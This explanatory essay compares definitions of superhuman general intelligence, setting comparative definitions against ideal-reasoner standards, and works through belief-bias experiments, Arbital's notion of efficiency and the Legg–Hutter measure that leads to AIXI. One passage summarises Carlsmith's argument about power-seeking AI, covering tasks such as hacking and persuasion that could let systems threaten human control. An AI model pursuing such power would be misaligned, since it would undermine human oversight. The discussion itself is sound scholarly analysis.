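# How to define superhuman general intelligence: outperforming people or reasoning without human error

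## Two meanings of "superhuman general intelligence"

Superhuman general intelligence is ability beyond the human level across a broad range of tasks. Many writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) call it "superintelligence" or "artificial superintelligence" (ASI). It exceeds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places AGI at about the level of the median person and ASI far above that, on virtually everything people do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *AI as IA* (2025) notes that "super" in this usual sense means only more of the same general intelligence that people have.

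But human intelligence comes with characteristic mistakes, and "more of the same" leaves open what happens to them.

Imagine a system that settles research problems in mathematics and biology that no person can settle. One day a user gives it this argument and asks whether the conclusion follows:

> Nothing addictive is cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

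The system answers yes, but the right answer is no. Suppose that cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world, that every addictive brand was expensive, and that a few cheap brands were not addictive. Both premises would then be true and the conclusion false. The system accepted the argument because the conclusion is true in the actual world and so sounds right. Is the system superhuman?

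The argument comes, lightly reworded, from an experiment on people. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 undergraduates four short passages each, told them to take everything in the passages as true, and asked whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. Half of the conclusions did follow. Half were believable. The students accepted them at these rates:

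| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

The two kinds of invalid argument had the same logical form and differed only in the wording of their terms, yet the students accepted 92% of one kind and 8% of the other. Validity also affected their answers, since they accepted valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions far more often than invalid ones. But they answered correctly 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and only 27% of the time when they conflicted. The sample of 24 students was small, but the effect was large, and psychologists have found it many times since.

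So the imagined system makes a student's mistake while doing research that no professor could do. Both are plausible. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports of AI runs that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. As for the mistake, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people with language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text. On a difficult reasoning task, the models were generally more accurate than the people but were also swayed more by believable content.

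### Two definitions and four cases

A comparative definition calls a system superhuman when it outperforms a specified comparison group (a median adult, the best expert, or an organised group with tools) on a specified list of tasks. The imagined system easily meets this definition. It might even meet it on the cigarette argument, if the comparison group is the Plymouth students and the test is a long run of such arguments, because it would only have to be right more than 27% of the time.

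An ideal definition measures how close a system's reasoning comes to a standard of correct reasoning, regardless of how people score. The imagined system falls short of that standard, and one can point to the exact step where it does.

The ideal definition requires a standard of correct reasoning. Logic provides one for the cigarette argument, but decisions under uncertainty are harder, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. An action is "dominated" if some other action does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Nearly everyone agrees that a rational agent should reject a dominated action, assuming that finding out it is dominated takes no effort. Usually several actions remain, each best in a different state. One reasonable rule is to choose the action with the best average outcome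 across states, another is to choose the one with the best worst-case outcome, and the two can lead to different choices. Dominitz and Manski hold that there is no single optimal way to choose at this point, only reasonable ones. A standard of correct reasoning may therefore rule out many errors without identifying one perfect reasoner.

The two definitions give the same verdict on some systems and opposite verdicts on others.

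Perfection has a clear meaning in chess. Hutter (2012) points out in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that searching every line to the end of the game would give optimal play, although this requires far too much computation to do in practice. A machine that managed it would beat everyone and never err, so it would be superhuman at chess in both senses. The counterpart for reasoning in general is AIXI, a theoretical agent that is uncomputable.

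The system that accepts the cigarette argument is better than people but error-prone. A milder real example is LLaMA-3 70B, a language model from Meta. In a test described in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (2024), it drew a correct conclusion from 58.89% of valid syllogisms, compared with 44.63% for people. The model and the people tended to have low accuracy on the same forms of argument, with a correlation of 0.80 between their accuracies. The model is old, and its scores are no guide to current systems, but the result shows that a machine can outperform people on average and still have trouble with many of the same arguments.

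A system can be free of errors without being generally intelligent. A correct pocket calculator makes no mistakes within the range of its display and beats every human at long multiplication, but nobody would call it a general intelligence. Hutter describes a theorem prover that produces true statements regardless of whether they matter as "not too intelligent". A program that plays perfect noughts and crosses also never errs, but a careful child can draw every game against it.

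The fourth case, neither better nor error-free, is the undergraduate who accepts the cigarette argument. Most of us are in this one.

A definition of superhuman intelligence based only on freedom from error would include the calculator, because a system can avoid error by attempting very little. An ideal definition therefore has to require breadth as well. The comparative definition has the opposite problem, since it counts the imagined researcher as superhuman despite the researcher's mistake.

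Writers can easily shift from one meaning to the other without noticing. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines ASI as AI that outperforms all humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks. It then infers that ASI would reason about morality at a level no human can match, citing human limitations such as cognitive biases. If moral reasoning is one of those tasks, ASI would outperform humans at it by definition, but it wouldn't necessarily be free of their biases. A system might outdo every moral philosopher because it remembers more cases and considers more consequences, while still judging each case with the same biases people have.

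### Narrow and general ability

The word "general" rules out systems that are superhuman in only one domain. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could only play chess. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo (which plays Go) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) from ASI for the same reason. They also warn that real systems may have jagged profiles, performing far above people on some tasks and below them on others. A general system that tended to accept bad arguments with believable conclusions would be jagged in this way. How much that weakness matters depends on how many other tasks involve checking arguments, and nearly every task does.

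### Errors that scatter and errors that lean

A random error scatters in all directions. A systematic error leans the same way each time, and so an observer can predict it. Suppose that each of *n* independent estimates equals the truth plus a fixed lean *b* plus random noise with variance σ². The expected squared error of their average is then

*b*² + σ²/*n*.

More estimates shrink the second term towards zero but do not change the first. Dominitz and Manski study a practical example. Election polls in the United States commonly get responses from fewer than 2% of the people approached. If the people who answer differ in their politics from those who do not, a poll ten times as large with the same response rate is wrong by about as much. Reducing this error requires a different kind of data or a credible assumption about the people who do not answer. Dominitz and Manski would call a machine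 "superhuman" if it handled such missing data better than people do, and "superintelligent" if it somehow solved the problem. Their terms apply the distinction between comparative and ideal meanings to a single task.

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in human judgement. The students' preference for believable conclusions is a bias because it is predictable. An experimenter can write an invalid argument with a believable conclusion and know beforehand that most students will accept it.

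Ignorance differs from error. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence can't be expected to know the exact number, but people shouldn't expect to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate. Arbital calls an agent "efficient" relative to some people, within a domain, if it makes no real error that those people could systematically predict. The imagined researcher fails this test, since anyone who has read Evans and colleagues could write an argument that it would misjudge.

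Efficiency falls between the two definitions. Like the ideal definition, it concerns errors, but the standard is human performance. A commenter on the same page objects to making efficiency part of the meaning of "superintelligence", arguing that most of the consequences people care about, economic or dangerous, would arrive with systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, well before any system was smarter in every way. That seems right about the consequences, but the term is still useful for describing what a stronger system would have to be like.

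### Rational belief and rational action

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of rationality. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, define epistemic rationality as holding beliefs that fit the available evidence, and instrumental rationality as taking appropriate action given one's goals and beliefs. An agent can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, a chess program that picks strong moves but badly overestimates its chances of winning is instrumentally rational but not very epistemically rational. Neither definition covers whether the goals are worth having.

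Stanovich and West also give evidence that intelligence, as IQ tests measure it, is only weakly related to rationality in people. Among university students, its correlations with performance on a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks run from about 0.20 to 0.35, so it accounts for only about 4% to 12% of the variation in performance. The tendency to weigh evidence in favour of one's own side is almost unrelated to intelligence. Machines need not share this pattern, but the findings mean we can't assume that a system avoids such mistakes just because it is highly intelligent.

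No physical system could be perfectly rational. Standard theories of decision assume that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what it already believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who pointed out that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would be obliged to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Bounded rationality instead means reasoning as well as limited time, memory and information allow. By this standard, a system that declines to compute the digit has made no mistake. Accepting the cigarette argument is still a mistake, because a research-grade system has the time, memory and information to reject it.

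Researchers disagree about what counts as an error in human reasoning. *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000) describes almost two decades of contentious debate over how to interpret the gap between how people reason and models of how they should. Some supposed errors may be sensible behaviour judged by the wrong standard, so the meaning of "free of human error" is disputed too.

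### Training on human text, and reasoning learned from a culture

Developers make a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-made text, one small piece at a time. If it gave probability *p* to the piece that actually came next, it incurs a penalty of −log *p*, and the training procedure adjusts the model so as to lower the average penalty. The target is what people wrote, true or false. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model produces answers, and developers reward outcomes, such as a program that passes its tests or a correct solution to a mathematical problem. That reward does not depend on whether a person would have reached the answer the same way. (Where the reward comes from human raters, human judgement is of course back in the loop.)

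A system made like this starts out from culturally shaped reasoning, meaning the habits of inference, the concepts and the standards of proof that people learn from their society. This shaping can improve reasoning as well as distort it. In one of Stanovich and West's examples, one person in 1,000 has a virus, and a test catches every case but also gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, there would be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has roughly a 1 in 51, or 2%, chance of being infected. Many people say 95%. People have to learn the correct method from their culture, which developed it but doesn't teach it reliably.

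The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense* calls such teachable rules and strategies of thinking "mindware". Stanovich and West add that learned material, such as astrology, can also interfere with good thinking. People learn both kinds from teachers and books, and both are in the text that developers use for pretraining. A system that discarded everything it had learned from human culture would therefore lose probability theory as well as astrology.

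Not every human error is cultural in this sense. Told that a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and that the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many students at highly selective universities say that the ball costs 10p, though the correct answer is 5p. Stanovich and West attribute this error to the way the brain saves effort, not to a gap in teaching. A language model doesn't have a human brain, but people wrote its training text, which may contain their wrong answers.

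### What the term should mean, and what the system would be like

What "superhuman general intelligence" ought to mean is a separate question from whether a system that deserved the name would still fall for the cigarette argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a useful parallel in arithmetic. The axioms determine which sums are correct, while the psychology of arithmetic describes how people actually add. People's mistakes would not refute the axioms, and a teacher could not use the axioms to predict which mistakes a class will make.

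Conceptual analysis and philosophical argument mainly help clarify what the term means, by showing what a proposed definition would include or leave out. Surveys and policy documents show which meaning people already use. Learning theory, training experiments, controlled tests of models and the record of systems that already surpass people in some domain help show what such a system would be like, and forecasts do so more weakly. Mathematical theory helps with both questions, since it can define an ideal precisely and prove that no system that could be built would reach it. If greater ability reliably removed human errors, the two definitions would pick out nearly the same systems, and the choice between them would matter little.

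## Definitions that compare a system with people

A comparative definition must specify which people the system has to outperform, on which tasks, by how much, and what tools the people may use. Most authors specify the first two and leave the rest open. These choices affect how many human errors a "superhuman" system could still make. A system that only has to beat one tired adult can make most of the same mistakes as that adult. A system that has to beat a research institute at everything the institute does must at least avoid the mistakes that the institute's own staff would catch.

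### Beating the cleverest person

The best-known early definition comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with individual people, covers every intellectual activity and requires a large margin. It doesn't specify whether the person can use a library or work with colleagues.

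Good's argument depends on only one intellectual activity, designing machines. An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The definition requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, but a machine that designed machines brilliantly and wrote poetry badly would start the same process. However, people design machines in teams, so the argument requires a machine that surpasses a whole engineering department, while the definition only requires one that surpasses each engineer individually. Good also guessed that people would probably build the first such machine in their own image, but he declined to guess what principles the later, machine-designed ones would follow.

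The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given two definitions. The first, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), requires a system to be much smarter than "the best human brains" in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, social skills and "general wisdom". The word "practically" allows the system to do worse than people in a few fields. "General wisdom" is an odd item on the list, because there is no agreed test for it and because we call people wise partly for avoiding mistakes. Including it brings a little of the ideal of reasoning without error into a comparative definition, but only a little, since a system could be wiser than the wisest person alive and still sometimes be foolish.

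Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* drops the list. There the system must greatly exceed "humans", no longer "the best human brains", in virtually all "domains of interest". The newer wording is vaguer about which people count, and it doesn't say whose interest picks out the domains. (One critic, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, also charges that the book uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence.)

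The book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which affect error differently. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A person who thought a thousand times faster would make a year's worth of mistakes in about nine hours. The extra time for checking would help them catch hasty slips, but not a flawed argument that still looked sound on the tenth reading. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now. Pooling their answers cancels only the errors that vary from one intellect to another. If a system accepts the cigarette argument, a million copies of it will accept it too. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter, and it is the only form defined by better thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the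 book, treats the forms as ways in which intelligence can be better, and suggests that collective organisation may just be a means to greater speed or quality. That seems right, and it means a system can count as superintelligent through speed or numbers alone while reasoning exactly as people do.

### Percentiles and margins

"Far" and "greatly" are hard to measure. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2024) uses percentiles instead. An "emerging" system performs roughly as well as an unskilled person. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The restriction to skilled adults matters because the median adult can't translate Finnish at all, so a system could beat the median adult by knowing a dozen words.

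A percentile ranks a system against people without measuring how often it is wrong. If the best human reasoner gets 80% of a hard set of arguments right, a system that gets 81% right outranks everyone and reaches the top level, even though nearly a fifth of its answers are wrong. If people find those arguments hard because of a shared bias, the system may well be wrong on the same ones. A percentile scale can't detect an error that everyone in the comparison group makes, because nobody in the group ranks higher for avoiding it.

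Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, grades performance within a domain by margin as well as by rank. "Par-human" performance is about as good as most people's. A "weakly superhuman" system is better than all people most of the time, and better than most people all of the time. A "strongly superhuman" system is better than everybody by a significant margin. Performance is "optimal" if nothing could improve on it. Yudkowsky calls a system superintelligent if it is either strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

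Yudkowsky needs the extra grade because even a perfect player can't be sure of winning games like noughts and crosses. A definition that demanded a clear win in every domain would therefore exclude every possible system. His definition compares the system with people in most domains, but measures it against correct play in the few where people already perform perfectly.

### A research field with the tools of 2010

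*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, gives the most detailed comparison group. It requires ASI to outperform large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The report uses collectives because a single ASI might run as millions of copies working in parallel, and it would be hard to say whether to compare that with one person or a group. A collective's performance means the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from all of humanity could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size, so outperforming a poorly coordinated group is not enough.

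According to the report, an ASI should, at a minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and cultural artefacts available in 2010. Even 10,000 experts would put in 100,000 person-years. The report compares the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

| | Which people | Which tasks | Margin | Tools |
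|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any individual | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts, for ten years | Virtually all human activities | Reliably better | Those of 2010 |

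The definition specifies 2010 because tools and education make people more capable. If the people in the comparison could use any existing tool, new inventions would keep raising the threshold, and a system could stop being superhuman without changing. In the extreme case Genewein and colleagues describe, people could in principle match an ASI on any task by building one and asking it for the answer, so no system could ever beat them. Genewein and colleagues judge that limiting the tools to those of 2010 prevents this, because the group could not build an ASI and still solve the task within its ten years. The word "cultural" means that the experts also get the textbooks and methods of 2010.

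This solution gives a system that has read everything published since 2010 an advantage unrelated to its intelligence. If somebody solved a problem in 2016, the system only needs to have read the paper. The threshold is therefore most meaningful for problems that are still open. Nobody can run the test, either, because it requires 20,000 experts who have forgotten the last decade and a half. People will have to judge whether a system has passed by estimating what such a group would have done.

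The meaning of "outperform" is also unclear when time is involved. The third version of the report gives the people ten years and sets no separate speed requirement for the system. A system that reached the group's result in an afternoon would presumably count as better, but one that took forty years to reach a slightly better result is harder to classify.

Another way to handle improving tools is a standard of human obsolescence. People may use the best tools of the day, including the system itself, and the system counts as superhuman once they can add nothing to its work. But people who have the system can always match it by passing on its answer, so this standard measures what people can contribute rather than who performs better. A system that had produced more science than every university put together would not qualify if someone still caught one bad argument a year in its research.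 Fixing the date of the tools keeps the comparison between the system and people who don't have it, which is closer to what most writers mean by "superhuman".

An organised field has referees, rival laboratories and statisticians, and somebody in it would spot the flaw in the cigarette argument. A system that outperformed the field at checking arguments could not fall for it often. But the system might still share any mistake that the whole field makes. The experts would hold the assumptions of 2010, and ten thousand people trained from the same textbooks can all make the same mistake.

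Genewein and colleagues also mention a case between their categories, in which a system performs at expert level, but no higher, across a very broad range of tasks. Such a system would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, because no person is an expert surgeon, tax lawyer and Sanskrit scholar at once. It would still fail Good's definition completely, because it would not surpass the best specialist at anything.

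### Tasks that confer power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) asks which systems could threaten human control of the world. He therefore says a system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together, but it should be able to automate those tasks almost fully.

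Carlsmith says that a system can meet his standard without being AGI or superintelligent. The standard suits his purpose better than either of those concepts, because a system that took over a power grid would be just as worrying if it did badly at unrelated tasks. He admits that the standard is imprecise, and that the tasks that confer power change with society and technology. He also deliberately set the threshold low, so some systems that meet it would not be very threatening on their own. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

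This is too narrow to define superhuman *general* intelligence, and Carlsmith doesn't offer it as a definition. It is useful for seeing how loosely power and freedom from error are connected. In hacking, an attack either gets in or it doesn't, so a system that practises will soon lose habits that fail. Feedback in political strategy is slow and ambiguous, so a strategist can hold a wrong theory for a whole career. A system could be better than any person at both and still make human errors in political strategy.

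For those who want more precision, he prefers to set the threshold at the level of automation where unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Forecasters often use criteria of this kind. This threshold adds price to the comparison, which none of the definitions above include. A machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician, but at a billion dollars each, would meet Good's criterion for that activity but not this one.

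### Learning instead of performing

All these definitions are based on what a system can already do. A system that knew nothing about Danish tax law would score zero on a test of it before studying it, even if it could master the subject better than any Danish accountant within an hour.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) defines Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The paper measures SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

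They sort existing definitions of AGI by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by the scope of the tasks, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They then ask whether each of the main definitions is feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and find that each fails at least one of these tests. Definitions that cover every computable task are infeasible because a system with finite resources can't do well at infinitely many tasks. Definitions modelled on human ability are inconsistent, in their view, because human ability isn't general. Definitions based on performance are hard to assess because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

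Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human ability isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is superb compared with other people but not compared with ordinary chess programs, and writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. In their view, people look general to themselves because they can't perceive the tasks they are unable to do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, which would succeed in every computable environment. They say a human brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems with what they do have.

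Both sides are probably right about what they describe, but their dispute affects "general" much more than "superhuman". Even if people are specialists, a system can still outperform them across all their specialities, which is what most definitions of superintelligence require. The feasibility objection is also weaker than it looks. It relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best on every problem. But a definition doesn't have to count all problems equally. The Legg–Hutter score, for example, gives simpler environments more weight.

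The definition of SAI leaves "useful" undefined, so its list of tasks is as open as Bostrom's "domains of interest". For tasks outside the human range, there are no people to compare with, so the "superhuman" part of the definition doesn't apply. Speed of learning also doesn't show what a system has learned. An apprentice who picks up a master's methods in a week picks up the master's bad habits too. The requirement to *exceed* people gives some protection against this, but no more than in any other comparative definition.

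People have stable biases that may have served their ancestors well but now lead them astray in matters such as statistics with many variables. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest, as the other definitions do not, that designers could aim specialised systems at these matters. Such systems would be most reliable where people are least reliable, whether or not any of them was generally intelligent.

### Whether there is a scale to be above

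Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is a single scale of intelligence, or at least one that isn't arbitrary. The word "superhuman" suggests such a scale, with the system placed above people.

One definition of intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Under this definition, intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Expressing it as one number would require dividing all cognitive tasks into types, weighting each type, measuring performance on each and combining the results. Someone else could choose different types and weights with equal justification and get a very different ranking. Using people as the yardstick doesn't solve this problem, because human abilities are themselves a peculiar selection. People acquire language easily and are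 poor at abstract logic, whereas a dolphin would choose tasks that suit its own abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that "general intelligence" names anything real, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people have a set of more specific abilities. This is the weaker part of their case, because people who score well on one mental test do tend to score well on others, which is why IQ has predictive value. But their argument doesn't depend on Gardner being right about people. A correlation found in one species might not hold for machines built differently, so a machine's high IQ score doesn't show that it has the other abilities that go with such a score in a person.

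Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which are superhuman at some things and well below human level at others. Schneider's examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. She argues that matching a normal human would require making such a system *worse* at some things, so AI may never pass through a human-like stage as it improves. (Her examples of what chatbots do badly, such as counting, come from an older generation.) Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, and they also don't think there is a single well-defined direction of improvement. They call AI "strange intelligence", meaning that it combines abilities and failures in patterns unfamiliar to people.

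A small invented example shows where the objection works and where it stops working. Three reasoners take tests of two kinds:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 |
| Savant system | 95 | 30 |
| All-round system | 70 | 65 |

If task A has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and task B has the weight 1 − *w*, the person scores 60 whatever *w* is, and the savant system scores 30 + 65*w*. The system beats the person only if *w* is above about 0.46, so whether it is "more intelligent than a person" depends entirely on a weight that nobody can justify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe this problem.

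The all-round system scores 65 + 5*w*, which is above 60 for every possible weight. The same holds for any way of combining the scores, as long as doing better on a task never lowers the total. So a system that is better on every dimension escapes the objection. Carlsmith makes the related point that a mansion can be better to live in than a shack, even though many things make a house good to live in.

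But only the verdict that the system is above people avoids this arbitrariness. How *far* above remains arbitrary, and so does the ranking of the two systems, since the savant system overtakes the all-round one once *w* passes about 0.58. "Far surpass" and "greatly exceeds" both imply an overall distance, which the example can't provide. These phrases make better sense if they require a large margin on each task separately.

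The list of dimensions is also a problem. Task A might be "judging arguments", and the all-round system's 70 might be an average of 95 on arguments with neutral content and 45 on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. If the person scores 60 on both, the system no longer wins on every task once task A is split in two. The finer the division, the more likely it is that people win somewhere. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for some losses, but whether they are few depends on how we divide and count the domains. In practice this may not matter much, because if people keep an edge only in a few narrow areas, any sensible division will put the system ahead.

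Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone will build a system that is better than people at virtually everything. They expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two differ in architecture, and they think a system with a savant-like mix of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely. Their prediction could be correct even if the idea of all-round superiority is coherent.

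They also warn against reading too much into a single failure. Image classifiers make bizarre mistakes on pictures altered in ways that people can't see, and critics have taken this as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, the system that accepts the cigarette argument might have outstanding general intelligence. Unlike the classifiers' mistakes, however, this is one that most students make, so the system's non-human architecture doesn't explain it well.

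### Efficiency relative to people

Arbital defines an agent as efficient relative to some people when it makes no error that they could systematically predict. The standard applies to both the agent's estimates (epistemic efficiency) and its strategies (instrumental efficiency).

Estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun illustrates the epistemic half of the definition. The Sun has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kg, roughly three-quarters of it hydrogen, and a hydrogen atom has a mass of about 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, which gives about 9 × 10⁵⁶ atoms. A system that treated the whole Sun as hydrogen would get 1.2 × 10⁵⁷, a third too many. Any physics student who knew of this error could predict that the system's estimate would be too high, so the system is not efficient relative to physics students. A system that accounted for the helium might still be 3% out, because nobody knows the exact composition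 of the Sun's interior. If no person could have predicted whether its estimate would be too high or too low, it would meet the standard.

Yudkowsky and Arbital both compare this with share prices. The share price of a large, heavily traded company is often wrong, in the sense that it later moves a lot. But people who claim they can use public information to reliably predict moves of 10% in a month are nearly always mistaken.

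An agent is instrumentally efficient if its strategy satisfies its own preferences at least as well as any strategy people can think of. Arbital illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If someone predicts that the machine will follow plan X, and we can think of a plan Y that would yield more paperclips, we should doubt the prediction. The machine won't necessarily choose Y, since it may have found an even better plan. If it does choose X, then probably Y had a flaw that we missed or X was better than it looked. An efficient agent's goals need not be sensible, because the definition judges its strategy by its own preferences.

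A superintelligence doesn't have to be omniscient to be efficient relative to people. Yudkowsky stresses that it would be bounded, with finite speed and incomplete knowledge. Genewein and colleagues list limits on any ASI, including imprecise measurements, problems that take too much computation, and questions that no algorithm can answer. Efficiency rules out only errors whose direction people can predict and the system can't.

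Efficiency requires more than outperforming people. Arbital points out that corporations outperform individuals at many tasks but are not efficient, because they still make errors that individuals can predict. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive, because many outsiders had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake but had no way to correct it. A system could likewise meet the threshold in *From AGI to ASI* by outperforming an organisation of tens of thousands of experts, and still be predictably wrong about some things.

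A commenter on Arbital's page argues that a system that beat people at *every* task would have to be efficient. The commenter assumes that the system never keeps a bias it knows about. Predicting the remaining errors in its own estimates is itself a task, so the system would be better at it than people are. If a person could predict such an error, the system could too, and would already have corrected it.

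The argument rests on two assumptions, and both can fail. The first is that the definition covers every task without exception, but most definitions specify "virtually all" tasks, which leaves room for this one. The second is that a system which can predict an error will notice it in time. The imagined researcher might explain belief bias perfectly when asked about it, then accept the cigarette argument during other work because nothing prompted a check. So a system's scores can't settle whether it is efficient, and someone has to look for errors that people can predict.

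Even full efficiency would fall short of the ideal definition. In 1920 astronomers generally supposed that the Sun was made of much the same mixture of elements as the Earth. Cecilia Payne found evidence in 1925 that it is mostly hydrogen, and her colleagues took several years to accept it. A system built in 1920 that shared the general belief would have greatly underestimated the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but it would have been efficient relative to every astronomer alive, because none of them could have predicted the error. By the 1930s any astronomy student could have predicted it, so the same system would no longer have counted as efficient, even though it had not changed.

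## Mathematical models of an ideal reasoner

Defining superhuman intelligence against an ideal reasoner rather than people requires an exact account of correct reasoning for an agent that doesn't yet know what kind of world it is in. Computer scientists have worked out such an account and proved things about it that no experiment could show, including that no machine will ever match it. A proof applies only to objects that meet its definitions, so its relevance to a real system depends on how closely the system fits them.

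### A score that covers every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the informal idea that an intelligent agent can achieve goals in many different environments. The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent answers with an action. Anything can trigger the reward, from a won game to a solved equation, so nearly any task fits this pattern. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent is then

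Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives its next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
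- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the definition also has to specify a "reference machine", the universal computer on which the programs run.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a typical intelligence test question. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of *k*, and it gives 58 for the fifth. Both answers fit the data, so only simplicity favours 10. Dominitz and Manski welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but they reject using Occam's razor to decide which environments count most.

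Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. The formula doesn't refer to people. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how a person would score, because much of the brain handles input from human sense organs, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might already come close to human scores. The scale therefore has a maximum and a minimum but no human score for comparison, so it can't show by itself that a system is superhuman.

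### How AIXI chooses an action

At the top of the scale is AIXI, an agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. A hypothesis covers what would happen after each action and what would bring reward.
2. Before it has observed anything, it gives each hypothesis the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple worlds start out more probable than complicated ones. This starting assignment is its prior.
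3. After each observation it applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, and then rescales the weights. A hypothesis that ruled out the observation drops to zero.
4. It considers every possible plan, including plans that depend on what it will see, and works out the expected reward of each under every remaining hypothesis. It averages these figures by the current weights and takes the first action of the best plan.

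AIXI chooses actions by their expected total reward, so it needs no separate rule for curiosity. It tries an unfamiliar action when the information is expected to raise later rewards by more than the reward lost in the trial.

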